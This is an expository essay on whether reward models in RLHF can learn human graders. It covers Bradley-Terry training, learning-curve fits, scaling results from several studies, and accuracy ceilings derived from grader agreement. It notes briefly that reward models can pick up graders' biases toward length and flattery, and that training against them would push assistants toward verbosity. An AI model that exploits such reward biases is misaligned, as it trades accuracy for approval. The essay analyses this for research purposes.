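# What reward model learning curves show about whether human graders can be learned

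## Graders, reward models and learning curves

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two AI outputs a grader will prefer. The grader can be a person, a pool of people, or another model. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During this training, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. People cannot judge every response a training run produces, so the reward model does it for them, and its errors about what they prefer can end up in the assistant.

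Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy. They keep some of the graders' verdicts out of training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the grader picked. Random guessing would get 50%. A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples or the number of parameters in the model. For reward models, the curve tends to climb and then slow down or stop. A climb doesn't by itself show that machines can learn human graders, nor does a plateau show that they can't, because each has several possible causes and only some of them involve the graders.

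### Collecting comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the grader preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an early and influential example from OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid contractors were shown pairs of summaries of the same post, some written by models and some by the original posters, and picked the better one. The contractors had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers kept checking the contractors' choices against their own. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

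Most developers now buy such data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract that costs about $500,000 and involves a long document of instructions and corner cases, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early data wasted. Graders see two responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale, which might have five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction.

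How graders' verdicts are filtered and combined into labels affects what a reward model learns. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected verdicts from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each comparison on a six-step scale. The team dropped any comparison for which even one person had rejected both responses as invalid. For each remaining comparison, they took the three verdicts closest together and averaged them, unless those three differed by more than two steps, in which case they discarded the comparison. Comparisons that averaged out to a tie stayed in the published collection of 40,476 but were left out of the reward model's training data. Agreement among the graders was then very high (a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.89), which Wang and colleagues attribute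 partly to the filtering. A reward model trained and tested on such labels learns to predict the average verdict of a pool of graders on comparisons where they roughly agreed, which is easier than predicting one contractor's verdicts on unfiltered comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from an existing language model. Developers attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores with verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

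P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the larger the gap, the surer the prediction. As Lambert points out, only the gap counts: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the graders' actual verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all training comparisons, of

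loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73% chance that the grader prefers A. If the grader picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the grader picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. A model that always gave each response a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 on every comparison. After each comparison, the training algorithm raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the verdict the grader didn't choose. That probability is 0.27 if the grader picks A and 0.73 if the grader picks B.

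This is logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that using the formula does not imply that human values are literally scalar or logistic. The formula is convenient, but no assignment of scores can reproduce the choices of a grader who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The main alternative to accuracy as a measure is log loss, which is the loss just defined, averaged over held-out comparisons. Suppose graders choose A 70% of the time on some kind of comparison, and three reward models give A a probability of 51%, 70% and 99%. All three score A higher, so all three have an accuracy of 70%, but their log losses are 0.69, 0.61 and 1.39. The first model barely favours A, the second matches the graders' behaviour exactly, and the third is so overconfident that its log loss is worse than if it had given both options 50%. Accuracy depends only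 on which option a model scores higher, so an accuracy curve can be flat while the log loss is still improving or getting worse.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) corrupted a growing share of the training labels and retrained two reward models each time. With 10% of the labels corrupted, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% until nearly a third of the labels were corrupted. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, however, shrank steadily as corruption increased.

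### The shape of a learning curve

The standard picture of a learning curve predates its use for reward models. At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on ever larger slices of the same data. They sketched a curve with three regions. With very little data the model can only guess; their image classifiers, choosing among 1,000 categories, stayed near chance until they had roughly 25 examples of each. Next comes a long region in which error falls as a power law, so that every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. Last comes a flat region, where no further improvement is possible. One formula covers the second and third regions:

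error(D) = E + aD^(−b).

D is the number of training examples, E is the floor that the error approaches, a sets how much removable error there is, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows. Hestness and colleagues found values of b mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, where existing theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Halving the removable error takes about seven times as much data at b = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at b = 0.07.

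*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) explains why error can follow a power law, using a simple learner that memorises every case it has met and fails on every new one. The learner's error after n examples is the probability that the next case is new. If a fixed number of cases all turn up equally often, the error falls exponentially. If a few cases are common and a long tail of others is rare, with the i-th most common case having a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−b), with b = α/(1+α). This gives b = 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.09 for α = 0.1, where the tail is much heavier. With noisy labels, the loss can't fall below a floor set by the noise, and the power law shows only after that floor is subtracted.

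*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) extends this reasoning to animals, factories and neural networks, and concludes that the shape of a curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur and only secondarily on the learner. Neither Hutter's basic model nor Novikov's includes generalisation between similar cases, which is most of what makes neural networks useful, so the exact exponents deserve little weight. The qualitative conclusion still applies to reward models. A curve may climb slowly just because the prompts are varied and many kinds of comparison are rare, not because the grader is hard to learn.

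The flat region is just as ambiguous. Hestness and colleagues attribute the floor to Bayes error, the error that remains for even the best possible predictor, and to other causes such as mislabelled examples, but they reached that floor only on toy problems, not on a real application. Their smaller speech recognisers levelled off because of the size of the network. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a network of 87 million parameters kept close to the trend on larger amounts of the same recordings. In Novikov's model, learning levels off for a different reason, because the learner forgets old situations as fast as it masters new ones. A plateau can also be temporary. Novikov cites a study of 1899 in which trainee telegraphists stopped improving for a while as they moved from reading letters to reading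 whole words.

Fitting the formula to a curve that is still falling can't reveal E, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reward model's accuracy rises from 65% with 8,000 comparisons to 70% with 64,000. Each row below is a curve of the form E + aD^(−b), converted into accuracy and chosen to pass through both points.

| Floor E | b | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 64 million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
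| 0.25 | 0.33 | 65.0% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 65.0% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 79.2% | 85% |
| 0 | 0.07 | 65.0% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 100% |

Within the measured range, the three curves never differ by more than about 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.7 points for a test set of 5,000 comparisons. So the same four measurements fit both a grader whom nobody can predict more than 75% of the time and a grader whom a large enough effort would predict perfectly. A smaller b can offset a lower floor, and the two fits look alike until the curve has visibly bent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes more generally that estimating the floor brings in uncertainty tied to the amplitude and the slope.

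Real fits behave the same way, though the best evidence comes from training language models, not reward models. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the curves of this family that fit a set of measurements almost equally well. On synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit were extended to 300 times the measured range, and their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of training runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fitted at least as well as the one returned by the standard procedure. Estimates of the floor can also differ. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted data reconstructed from a well-known 2022 study and got E = 1.82 where the original had 1.69, though part of that gap came from an optimiser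 that had stopped too early in the original work. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, treats extrapolating a curve as a prediction problem in its own right, which is also open to overfitting, and recommends testing the fit on points left out of it.

### What it means to learn a grader

No model can always predict the verdicts of a grader who judges the same comparison differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. We should not expect a reward model to predict such people's verdicts with 95% accuracy. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach against a given set of labels. It equals one minus the Bayes error, and researchers can estimate it from how often graders contradict themselves and each other.

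A grader is learnable in practice if existing training methods can produce a model that predicts the grader's verdicts close to the accuracy ceiling, on a stated distribution of comparisons, at an affordable cost. Without the ceiling, every inconsistent grader would count as unlearnable. The distribution must be stated because a reward model may predict verdicts on summaries well and verdicts on code badly. Specifying existing methods and cost separates this question from the one learning theorists ask when they prove that, in the worst case, no efficient learner can learn some functions.

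The definition requires a reward model to imitate the grader, even when the grader is wrong. Lambert stresses that the preferred response in a comparison is often just the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. Graders also tend to favor length, certain formatting and flattery, and a reward model that reproduces these biases gains held-out accuracy by doing so. Stiennon and colleagues knew of an earlier project whose summaries pleased the hired graders but struck the researchers as fairly poor. In their own project, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so even the researchers' judgments were not a firm standard of correctness.

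### The argument for learnability

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives as its first assumption, "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Intentions include more than graders' verdicts, and learning curves bear directly only on whether the verdicts can be learned.

1. Held-out accuracy rises steadily with more data and larger models.
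2. It levels off near the highest accuracy that the graders' own inconsistency allows.
3. Average accuracy on unseen comparisons is the right measure of having learned a grader.

Therefore, human graders are learnable in practice.

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project gave the first two premises some early support. Across seven reward models, each doubling of the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and each doubling of model size added about 1.8. A model with 6.7 billion parameters began to approach the accuracy of a single human. But the data doubled only three times, from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, and the accuracy with which one person predicts another's judgments is below the ceiling. Premise 1 would fail if well-tuned reward models stopped gaining accuracy from more data and parameters while they still had plenty of room to improve. Premise 2 would fail if a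 separate measurement of the graders' inconsistency showed that the ceiling was well above the plateau.

Premise 3 gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks like a choice of metric. The argument needs it to get from results on the test set to the comparisons that people care about, and the same summarisation project shows how the two can differ. The graders there had edited summaries to improve them, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured the improved version 82.8% of the time, against 84.1% for a separate group of people. On the edits that made a summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%. The reward model was therefore within two points of human performance on average but nearly fourteen points below it on these edits, and training an assistant against it would encourage the assistant to write at length. Premise 3 would fail if reward models close to the ceiling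 on average still differed systematically from their graders on the comparisons where a mistake matters most.

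## How accuracy has grown with data and model size

According to premise 1, held-out accuracy rises steadily with more data and larger models. The fairest test is to train and test reward models on labels from the same source, so that any gain reflects better prediction of the same graders. Few such experiments use human graders. Two that do, from 2020 and 2022, report how fast accuracy rises with both data and model size, but their results differ on which helps more.

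### Slopes from summaries and from conversations

In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of data and 1.8 with each doubling of model size. The total gains differed much more, at roughly 3 points from data and 11 from size, because the data doubled three times while the models grew from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which is more than six doublings.

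Their other tests suggest a similar gain from model size. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training comparisons, agreement with the graders rose from 62.4% with 1.3 billion parameters to 66.5% with 6.7 billion. Given a human-written summary and a copy with the participants' roles swapped, the larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. These gains are about 1.7 and 1.8 percentage points per doubling of model size.

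At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons from conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses. In a separate task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The team trained seven reward models, each about four times as large as the one before, from 13 million parameters to 52 billion. All seven first trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Each then went through the crowdworkers' comparisons only once, so its accuracy partway through training gives a sense of what a smaller dataset would have achieved. On the helpfulness comparisons alone, the results roughly fit

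accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10^4)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The constant 0.72 is the accuracy that the formula gives a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and in base 10 the slopes would be less than half as steep as with natural logarithms. But elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues write that log(64) ≈ 4.2, which is true only of natural logarithms. If the same base applies here, each doubling adds the coefficient times ln 2 (about 0.693), so doubling the data adds 1.0 points and doubling the model size adds 0.5.

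The two data slopes are almost the same, although one comes from summaries and the other from open-ended conversation. The size slopes differ nearly fourfold. For summaries, doubling the model size improved accuracy more than doubling the data, but for conversations, doubling the data improved it about twice as much as doubling the model size. That factor of two is the ratio of the two coefficients, so it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. The difference may be due to the extra training on StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which would have given Anthropic's small models an advantage that OpenAI's lacked. Or judging whether a summary is faithful to a post may be harder for a model than judging which reply is more helpful. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

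Bai and colleagues also trained their series of models on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published, but the results did not follow the same pattern. The models' behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. They suggest that this may be related to the summaries, which came from a model with about 6 billion parameters. The 2020 figure of 1.8 points per doubling of model size came from the same labels, so it may be the average of a jump and smaller gains on either side of it. Trends were also less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed the helpfulness comparisons with the red-teaming ones.

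Sampling error makes slopes this small hard to measure. Bai and colleagues had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons in their main dataset and usually held out 5%, or about 4,800. With accuracy near 72%, the standard error on a test of that size is about 0.65 percentage points, while the expected gain from doubling the data is 1.0 point. Testing all the models on the same comparisons removes some of this noise, but the trend is convincing only over several doublings.

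### What five more points would take

The table converts both sets of slopes into the cost of raising accuracy by five points, assuming that the trends continue.

| | Points per doubling of data | Five points from data alone | Points per doubling of size | Five points from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.1 | 4.5 doublings (23 times as much) | 1.8 | 2.8 doublings (7 times as large) |
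| Bai and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.8 doublings (28 times as much) | 0.5 | 10.3 doublings (about 1,300 times as large) |

By the Anthropic formula, going from 72% to 77% through data alone would take about 2.2 million comparisons instead of 80,000. Gaining the same five points through size alone would take a model with about 66 trillion parameters instead of 52 billion. The OpenAI slopes suggest that a larger model would be practical, but that more data would still take a lot of graders' time. The original 64,000 comparisons took thousands of hours, and five more points would need 1.5 million comparisons.

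"Steadily" in premise 1 therefore has to mean steadily per doubling. Each doubling requires as many new comparisons as have already been collected, so each extra comparison adds less accuracy than the last. In the Anthropic formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 80,000 adds 3.1 points, and the next 70,000 add only 0.9. On a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, the curve would appear to level off, even though the gain per doubling is constant. Anyone who reports a plateau should first check it on a logarithmic axis.

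A formula that is linear in the logarithm must eventually fail, because it rises without limit and accuracy can't exceed 100%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula reaches 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons. It fails much earlier if graders are inconsistent. If their inconsistency limits any predictor to 80%, for example, the formula passes that limit at about 17 million comparisons.

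The straight line is best understood as part of a curve that bends. Under the power law with a floor and exponent b, each doubling removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the removable error, so each gain is smaller than the last by the same fraction. With b = 0.07, gains shrink by about 5% per doubling, too little to notice over three or four doublings. With b = 0.33, they shrink by about 20%. In the invented example with accuracy rising from 65% to 70%, the curve with a limit of 75% gains 2.1 points in its first doubling and 1.3 in its third, while the curve with a limit of 100% gains 1.8 and then 1.6. Gains that shrink quickly with each doubling are a sign of a nearby limit, but detecting this takes a wide range of data sizes and a large test set.

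### More data and more kinds of data

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) extended the range of data more than tenfold. Graders wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the assistant, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons in weekly batches, held out 1,000 from each batch, and trained reward models of several sizes on the accumulating data. Larger models were more accurate when trained on a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising ("has not yet plateaued") when the data ran out.

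Yet Meta's final helpfulness model picked the grader's choice only 63.2% of the time on Meta's own helpfulness test, about nine points below the level in the Anthropic formula. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of comparisons, since Anthropic dropped those with the weakest preferences and Meta kept them. Meta's model was right 80.7% of the time when the grader had called one response significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The height of a learning curve thus depends heavily on how many weak preferences the test contains, and differences in height between studies are weak evidence of which graders are easier to learn.

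As the assistant improves, graders see better responses in each weekly batch of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses had high scores. A curve drawn from successive batches could therefore flatten because the comparisons were getting harder, even if the reward model was still improving on any fixed set.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, asked whether the benefit of more data depends on the dataset. They trained four models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on increasing amounts of four public datasets, each with 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's comparisons; LMSYS, which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models; SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; and UltraFeedback, in which the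 grader is a model.

Shen and colleagues found that, on every dataset, 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling of data than smaller models did. The Anthropic formula cannot represent this, because it adds the contribution of data to that of size, so doubling the data adds 1.0 points for every model. Larger models may already have learned, from their original training on text, much of what the comparisons would teach them, or they may be closer to the accuracy ceiling. Only the second explanation would mean that little remains to learn, and held-out accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

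SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of the data, whereas those trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half. This is only weak evidence that accuracy on HH-RLHF saturates early. If final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, which leaves 3.5 points to gain over the remaining 2 to 3.3 doublings, or 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling. That is no slower than the trend Bai and colleagues had fitted to their helpfulness comparisons.

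Results on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, were much less regular. More training data often left scores there unchanged and sometimes lowered them, and 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *CHARM* (2025) similarly reports that further training of an existing reward model on 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes substantially lowered its score on RM-Bench, another such collection. These results don't contradict premise 1, which concerns labels from the same source, because a model can get better at predicting one group of graders while getting worse at matching another standard. But they do limit what a developer can expect to gain from more comparisons by the same people.

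The number of comparisons is also a crude measure of how much there is to learn from them. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested this on mathematics, using a training set of 11,000 questions with many solutions to each. In one series they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other they used 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them. Both series start with about 55,000 solutions, spread over 11,000 questions in the first and about 1,400 in the second. Each reward model then chose the best of 4 or 64 new solutions, and the team counted how often the choice was correct. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

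The labels in that experiment recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human preferences. But its result agrees with Hutter's account of learning curves, in which progress depends on encountering new cases. A new question is more likely to supply a new case than a fortieth solution to an old question. Likewise, the 80,000 comparisons in the Anthropic formula may cover fewer than 80,000 new cases, because a typical conversation supplied about four of them. Doubling the number of conversations might help more than doubling the number of turns in each.

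Hou and colleagues are less optimistic about model size. Assistants trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on reasoning tasks than those trained with a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller reward model gave clearly better results on AlignBench, their test of general conversation. They suggest that learning human preferences may not scale and that the larger model may have overfitted noise in the labels. This explanation is a conjecture. The experiment measured the trained assistants, which can get worse for reasons unrelated to the reward model's held-out accuracy.

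### Results since 2025

Newer studies use larger datasets and stronger models, but few repeat the design of the older ones. Developers often train on a mix of human and AI labels, then test on public benchmarks whose labels come from other sources.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest recent equivalent to a same-source curve in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes and tested them on 41,507 others. Log loss on the held-out votes fell with more data and with larger models, a trend they describe as a power law. The best model improved on a single overall ranking of the assistants by several times as much as that ranking improved on guessing, so much of the predictable variation depended on the prompt.

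Unlike ordinary reward models, these models are given the prompt and the names of the two competing assistants, but not the responses. They learn which assistant people tend to prefer for a given kind of request. The curve shows that votes from a very large and mixed pool of people contain regularities that the models are still learning after hundreds of thousands of votes. It can't show how accurately a model that read the responses would predict the same votes. *WorldPM* (2025) used even more data, about 15 million pairs derived from StackExchange votes. Training loss kept falling over that range, but gains on separate tests appeared mainly where the questions had well-defined answers.

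In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, each labeled with which story got more votes. The model picked the more popular story in 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. That is strikingly high next to Meta's 63.2%, since creative writing is among the most subjective things to grade. But the dataset's makers had selected pairs partly by vote margin, and a total over many voters is steadier than one person's verdict. The result also covers only one dataset size and one model size, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with either.

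The same study shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the training method. When the 32-billion-parameter model served as the grader, an existing 4-billion-parameter model matched its verdicts 60.0% of the time. Training the small model to imitate written reasoning from a larger one raised this to 64.7%, and rewarding it for correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%. The difference between the two methods is larger than the gain that any of the older slopes would predict from a dozen doublings of data. A slope measured with one method can therefore underestimate the accuracy another would reach with the same comparisons.

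*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent experiment with varied model sizes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight reward models on 26 million comparisons, labelled by a combination of people, language models and other reward models. On one test, made up of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the models built on the Qwen3 family scored 65.3% with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.6% with 1.7 billion, 69.5% with 4 billion and 70.6% with 8 billion. Accuracy rose by about 1.4 points per doubling of model size on average, which is between the older values of 0.5 and 1.8. The last doubling added 1.1 points.

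The number of parameters is only a rough measure of a starting model's ability, so a slowdown within one family of models can't show that the graders have become unpredictable. The Qwen3 series might seem to be slowing down just above 70%, but a reward model built on Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 26 million comparisons, scored 77.3%. Changing the starting model added 6.7 points, which would take almost five doublings at the Qwen3 rate.

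Liu and colleagues also varied the data, using an early version of their collection with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on their starting model, but adding comparisons that had passed their checks kept raising the average score. Human corrections added 0.4 points to the average benchmark score when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each comparison and could use search engines and other tools.

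Checking the data changes what the reward model learns as well as how much, so this result doesn't directly show whether more data helps. A person with a search engine is a different grader from the same person without one, and the filters favour comparisons on which people and models agree. Both could make the labels more predictable. The benchmarks stayed the same and mostly measured something other than agreement with the people who did the checking. Therefore neither the flat curve for unchecked data nor the rising curve for checked data settles whether premise 1 is true. Similarly, *CDRRM* (2026) reports that a model that judges responses using written criteria stops improving after about 3,000 training examples, even when it gets 20,000. The paper attributes this to the criteria, which make the task much simpler. The early plateau therefore reflects the help the model receives more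 than any limit on learning graders.

The recent evidence on whether the older slopes have held is incomplete. Accuracy on human votes rises with model size at a rate of the same order as before, at least within one family of models. The large collections of votes show loss still falling as data grows well beyond the range of the early experiments, but they don't provide an accuracy slope to compare with the 1.1 points per doubling from 2020 or the 1.0 from 2022.

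### What a rising curve establishes

If graders' verdicts were unrelated to the prompt and the responses, a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons would stay at 50% however many comparisons it had trained on. Memorising old verdicts wouldn't help, since the test comparisons are new. A rising curve is therefore good evidence that graders' verdicts partly follow patterns and that existing training methods can find them. If accuracy is still rising at the end of the measured range, the model learned something from the last batch of comparisons that it hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

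A model can become more accurate by picking up a bias towards longer answers, so rising accuracy doesn't show that it has found the considerations the grader cares about most. The slope of the learning curve also doesn't show how much is left to learn. A reward model with 72% accuracy gets 28% of the comparisons wrong. Some of those are verdicts the grader might reverse on another day, some the model would get right with more data, and some may come from something stable in the grader that this kind of model would never pick up. The slope only measures how quickly the errors that more data would fix are currently shrinking.

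Meta's reward model predicted only 54.7% of verdicts correctly when graders had marked their preference as negligible or unsure. The graders may have been choosing almost at random, leaving little more to learn, or they may have had consistent reasons for their small preferences, which the model failed to learn. The rise in average accuracy is compatible with both explanations, so deciding between them requires a separate measurement of how consistent the graders are.

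## How high accuracy can go when graders disagree

Researchers usually measure how consistent graders are by showing the same comparison to two of them and counting how often their verdicts match. A machine can predict a person better than another person can, so its accuracy can exceed this rate of inter-grader agreement, though many treat the rate as the ceiling. Still, the agreement rate confines the accuracy ceiling to a fairly narrow range, and premise 2 depends on where in that range the ceiling lies.

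### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of the graders in a pool prefers response A in one comparison, and the label comes from a grader drawn at random. A predictor that sees the prompt and both responses, but doesn't know which grader will judge them, does best by always naming the more popular response, which gives it an accuracy of max(p, 1 − p). Two graders drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both pick A or both pick B. If 80% of graders prefer A, the best predictor is right 80% of the time, but two graders agree only 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). The predictor does better because it always names the majority's choice, whereas a randomly drawn grader prefers the other response 20% of the time.

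Each comparison in a test set has its own p. For a single comparison, m is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the agreement a is m² + (1 − m)². The ceiling C is the average of m over the test set, and the measured agreement A is the average of a.

For the lower end of the range, 1 − m is never larger than m, so (1 − m)² is at most m(1 − m), and a is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. Agreement is therefore no higher than the ceiling on any comparison, so the same is true of their averages, and C ≥ A. The two are equal only if m is either 1 or 1/2 on every comparison, meaning that graders are either unanimous or evenly split.

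The upper end follows from the identity (2m − 1)² = 2a − 1. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so (2C − 1)² is at most 2A − 1. Rearranging gives the full result:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling reaches the upper end of the range only if m is the same on every comparison, meaning that all comparisons are equally difficult. The range is widest, at 12.5 points, when agreement is 62.5%, and it shrinks to zero as agreement approaches 50% or 100%.

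These inequalities date back at least to *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), in which Cover and Hart studied a classifier that labels each new case by copying the label of the most similar case in its training data. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so the classifier behaves like another grader, and its error rate is the rate at which two graders disagree. If R is the Bayes error, this rate lies between R and 2R(1 − R), which is the same range in different notation. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two short proofs of the upper limit.

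The same formula applies to one person who judges everything twice, with that person's consistency replacing agreement between graders. For the ten people who chose the same side 68% of the time when asked again after three days, the accuracy ceiling would be between 68% and 80%. If some of them remembered their first answers, the true range is lower.

### The summarisation graders

In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that two contractors agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is therefore between 72% and about 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. It is 72% if the contractors are unanimous on 44% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 56%, and about 83% if every comparison splits them 83 to 17.

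Another measurement from the project helps to choose between these cases. On comparisons that several contractors had judged, a single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three contractors agreed with them 77% of the time. A majority vote is one way to predict the researcher's verdict, so the ceiling for any predictor on those comparisons should be at least 77%.

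How much a majority helps depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. In the coin-flip case, graders are unanimous on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest. On either kind, a majority of three contractors predicts a researcher's choice no better than one contractor does, so the majority should also agree with the researchers 72% of the time. In the equal-difficulty case, each contractor picks the popular response with probability m = 0.832, and the majority of three picks it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m), or about 0.925. The majority then agrees with a researcher with probability 0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168, or about 78%. The measured rate was 77%, much closer to the equal-difficulty prediction.

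The two measurements together narrow the range further. Let d = 2m − 1, the margin by which the popular response leads. Agreement of 72% means d² averages 0.44. A majority of three agrees with another person with probability 1/2 + (3 × average d² − average d⁴)/4, so agreement of 77% means d⁴ averages 0.24. Any test set with these two averages has a ceiling between about 80% and 82%. The calculation is sensitive to sampling error, though. Other agreement rates from the project have standard errors of two to four points. If the majority's true agreement rate were 75%, the range would be roughly 76% to 81%.

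This assumes that graders reach their verdicts independently and that researchers and contractors judge alike. The second assumption looks reasonable, since contractors agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, averaged over the training data, and agreed with one another about as often. Independence is more doubtful. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. The contractors also discussed difficult comparisons in their chat room. If some of their agreement came from these discussions, the formula overstates how well a predictor could do from the text alone.

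The ceiling also depends on which comparisons are tested. When choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tested them only on labels that contractors had given with high confidence, setting the confidence threshold so that those labels would agree with the researchers 80% of the time. That level of agreement would allow a ceiling of up to 89%. Comparing accuracy on this filtered set with the 80% to 82% ceiling estimated for unfiltered comparisons would therefore make the reward model seem closer to its limit than it was.

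### Matching people is not reaching the ceiling

In the project's test on news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the graders' choice 66.5% of the time, while the graders agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues correctly describe the model as nearly matching inter-grader agreement. But a model may be able to predict a grader's choice better than another grader does, because the other grader is inconsistent too. With 66.9% agreement, the accuracy ceiling could be as high as 79%, so the model could have been at its limit or more than twelve points below it.

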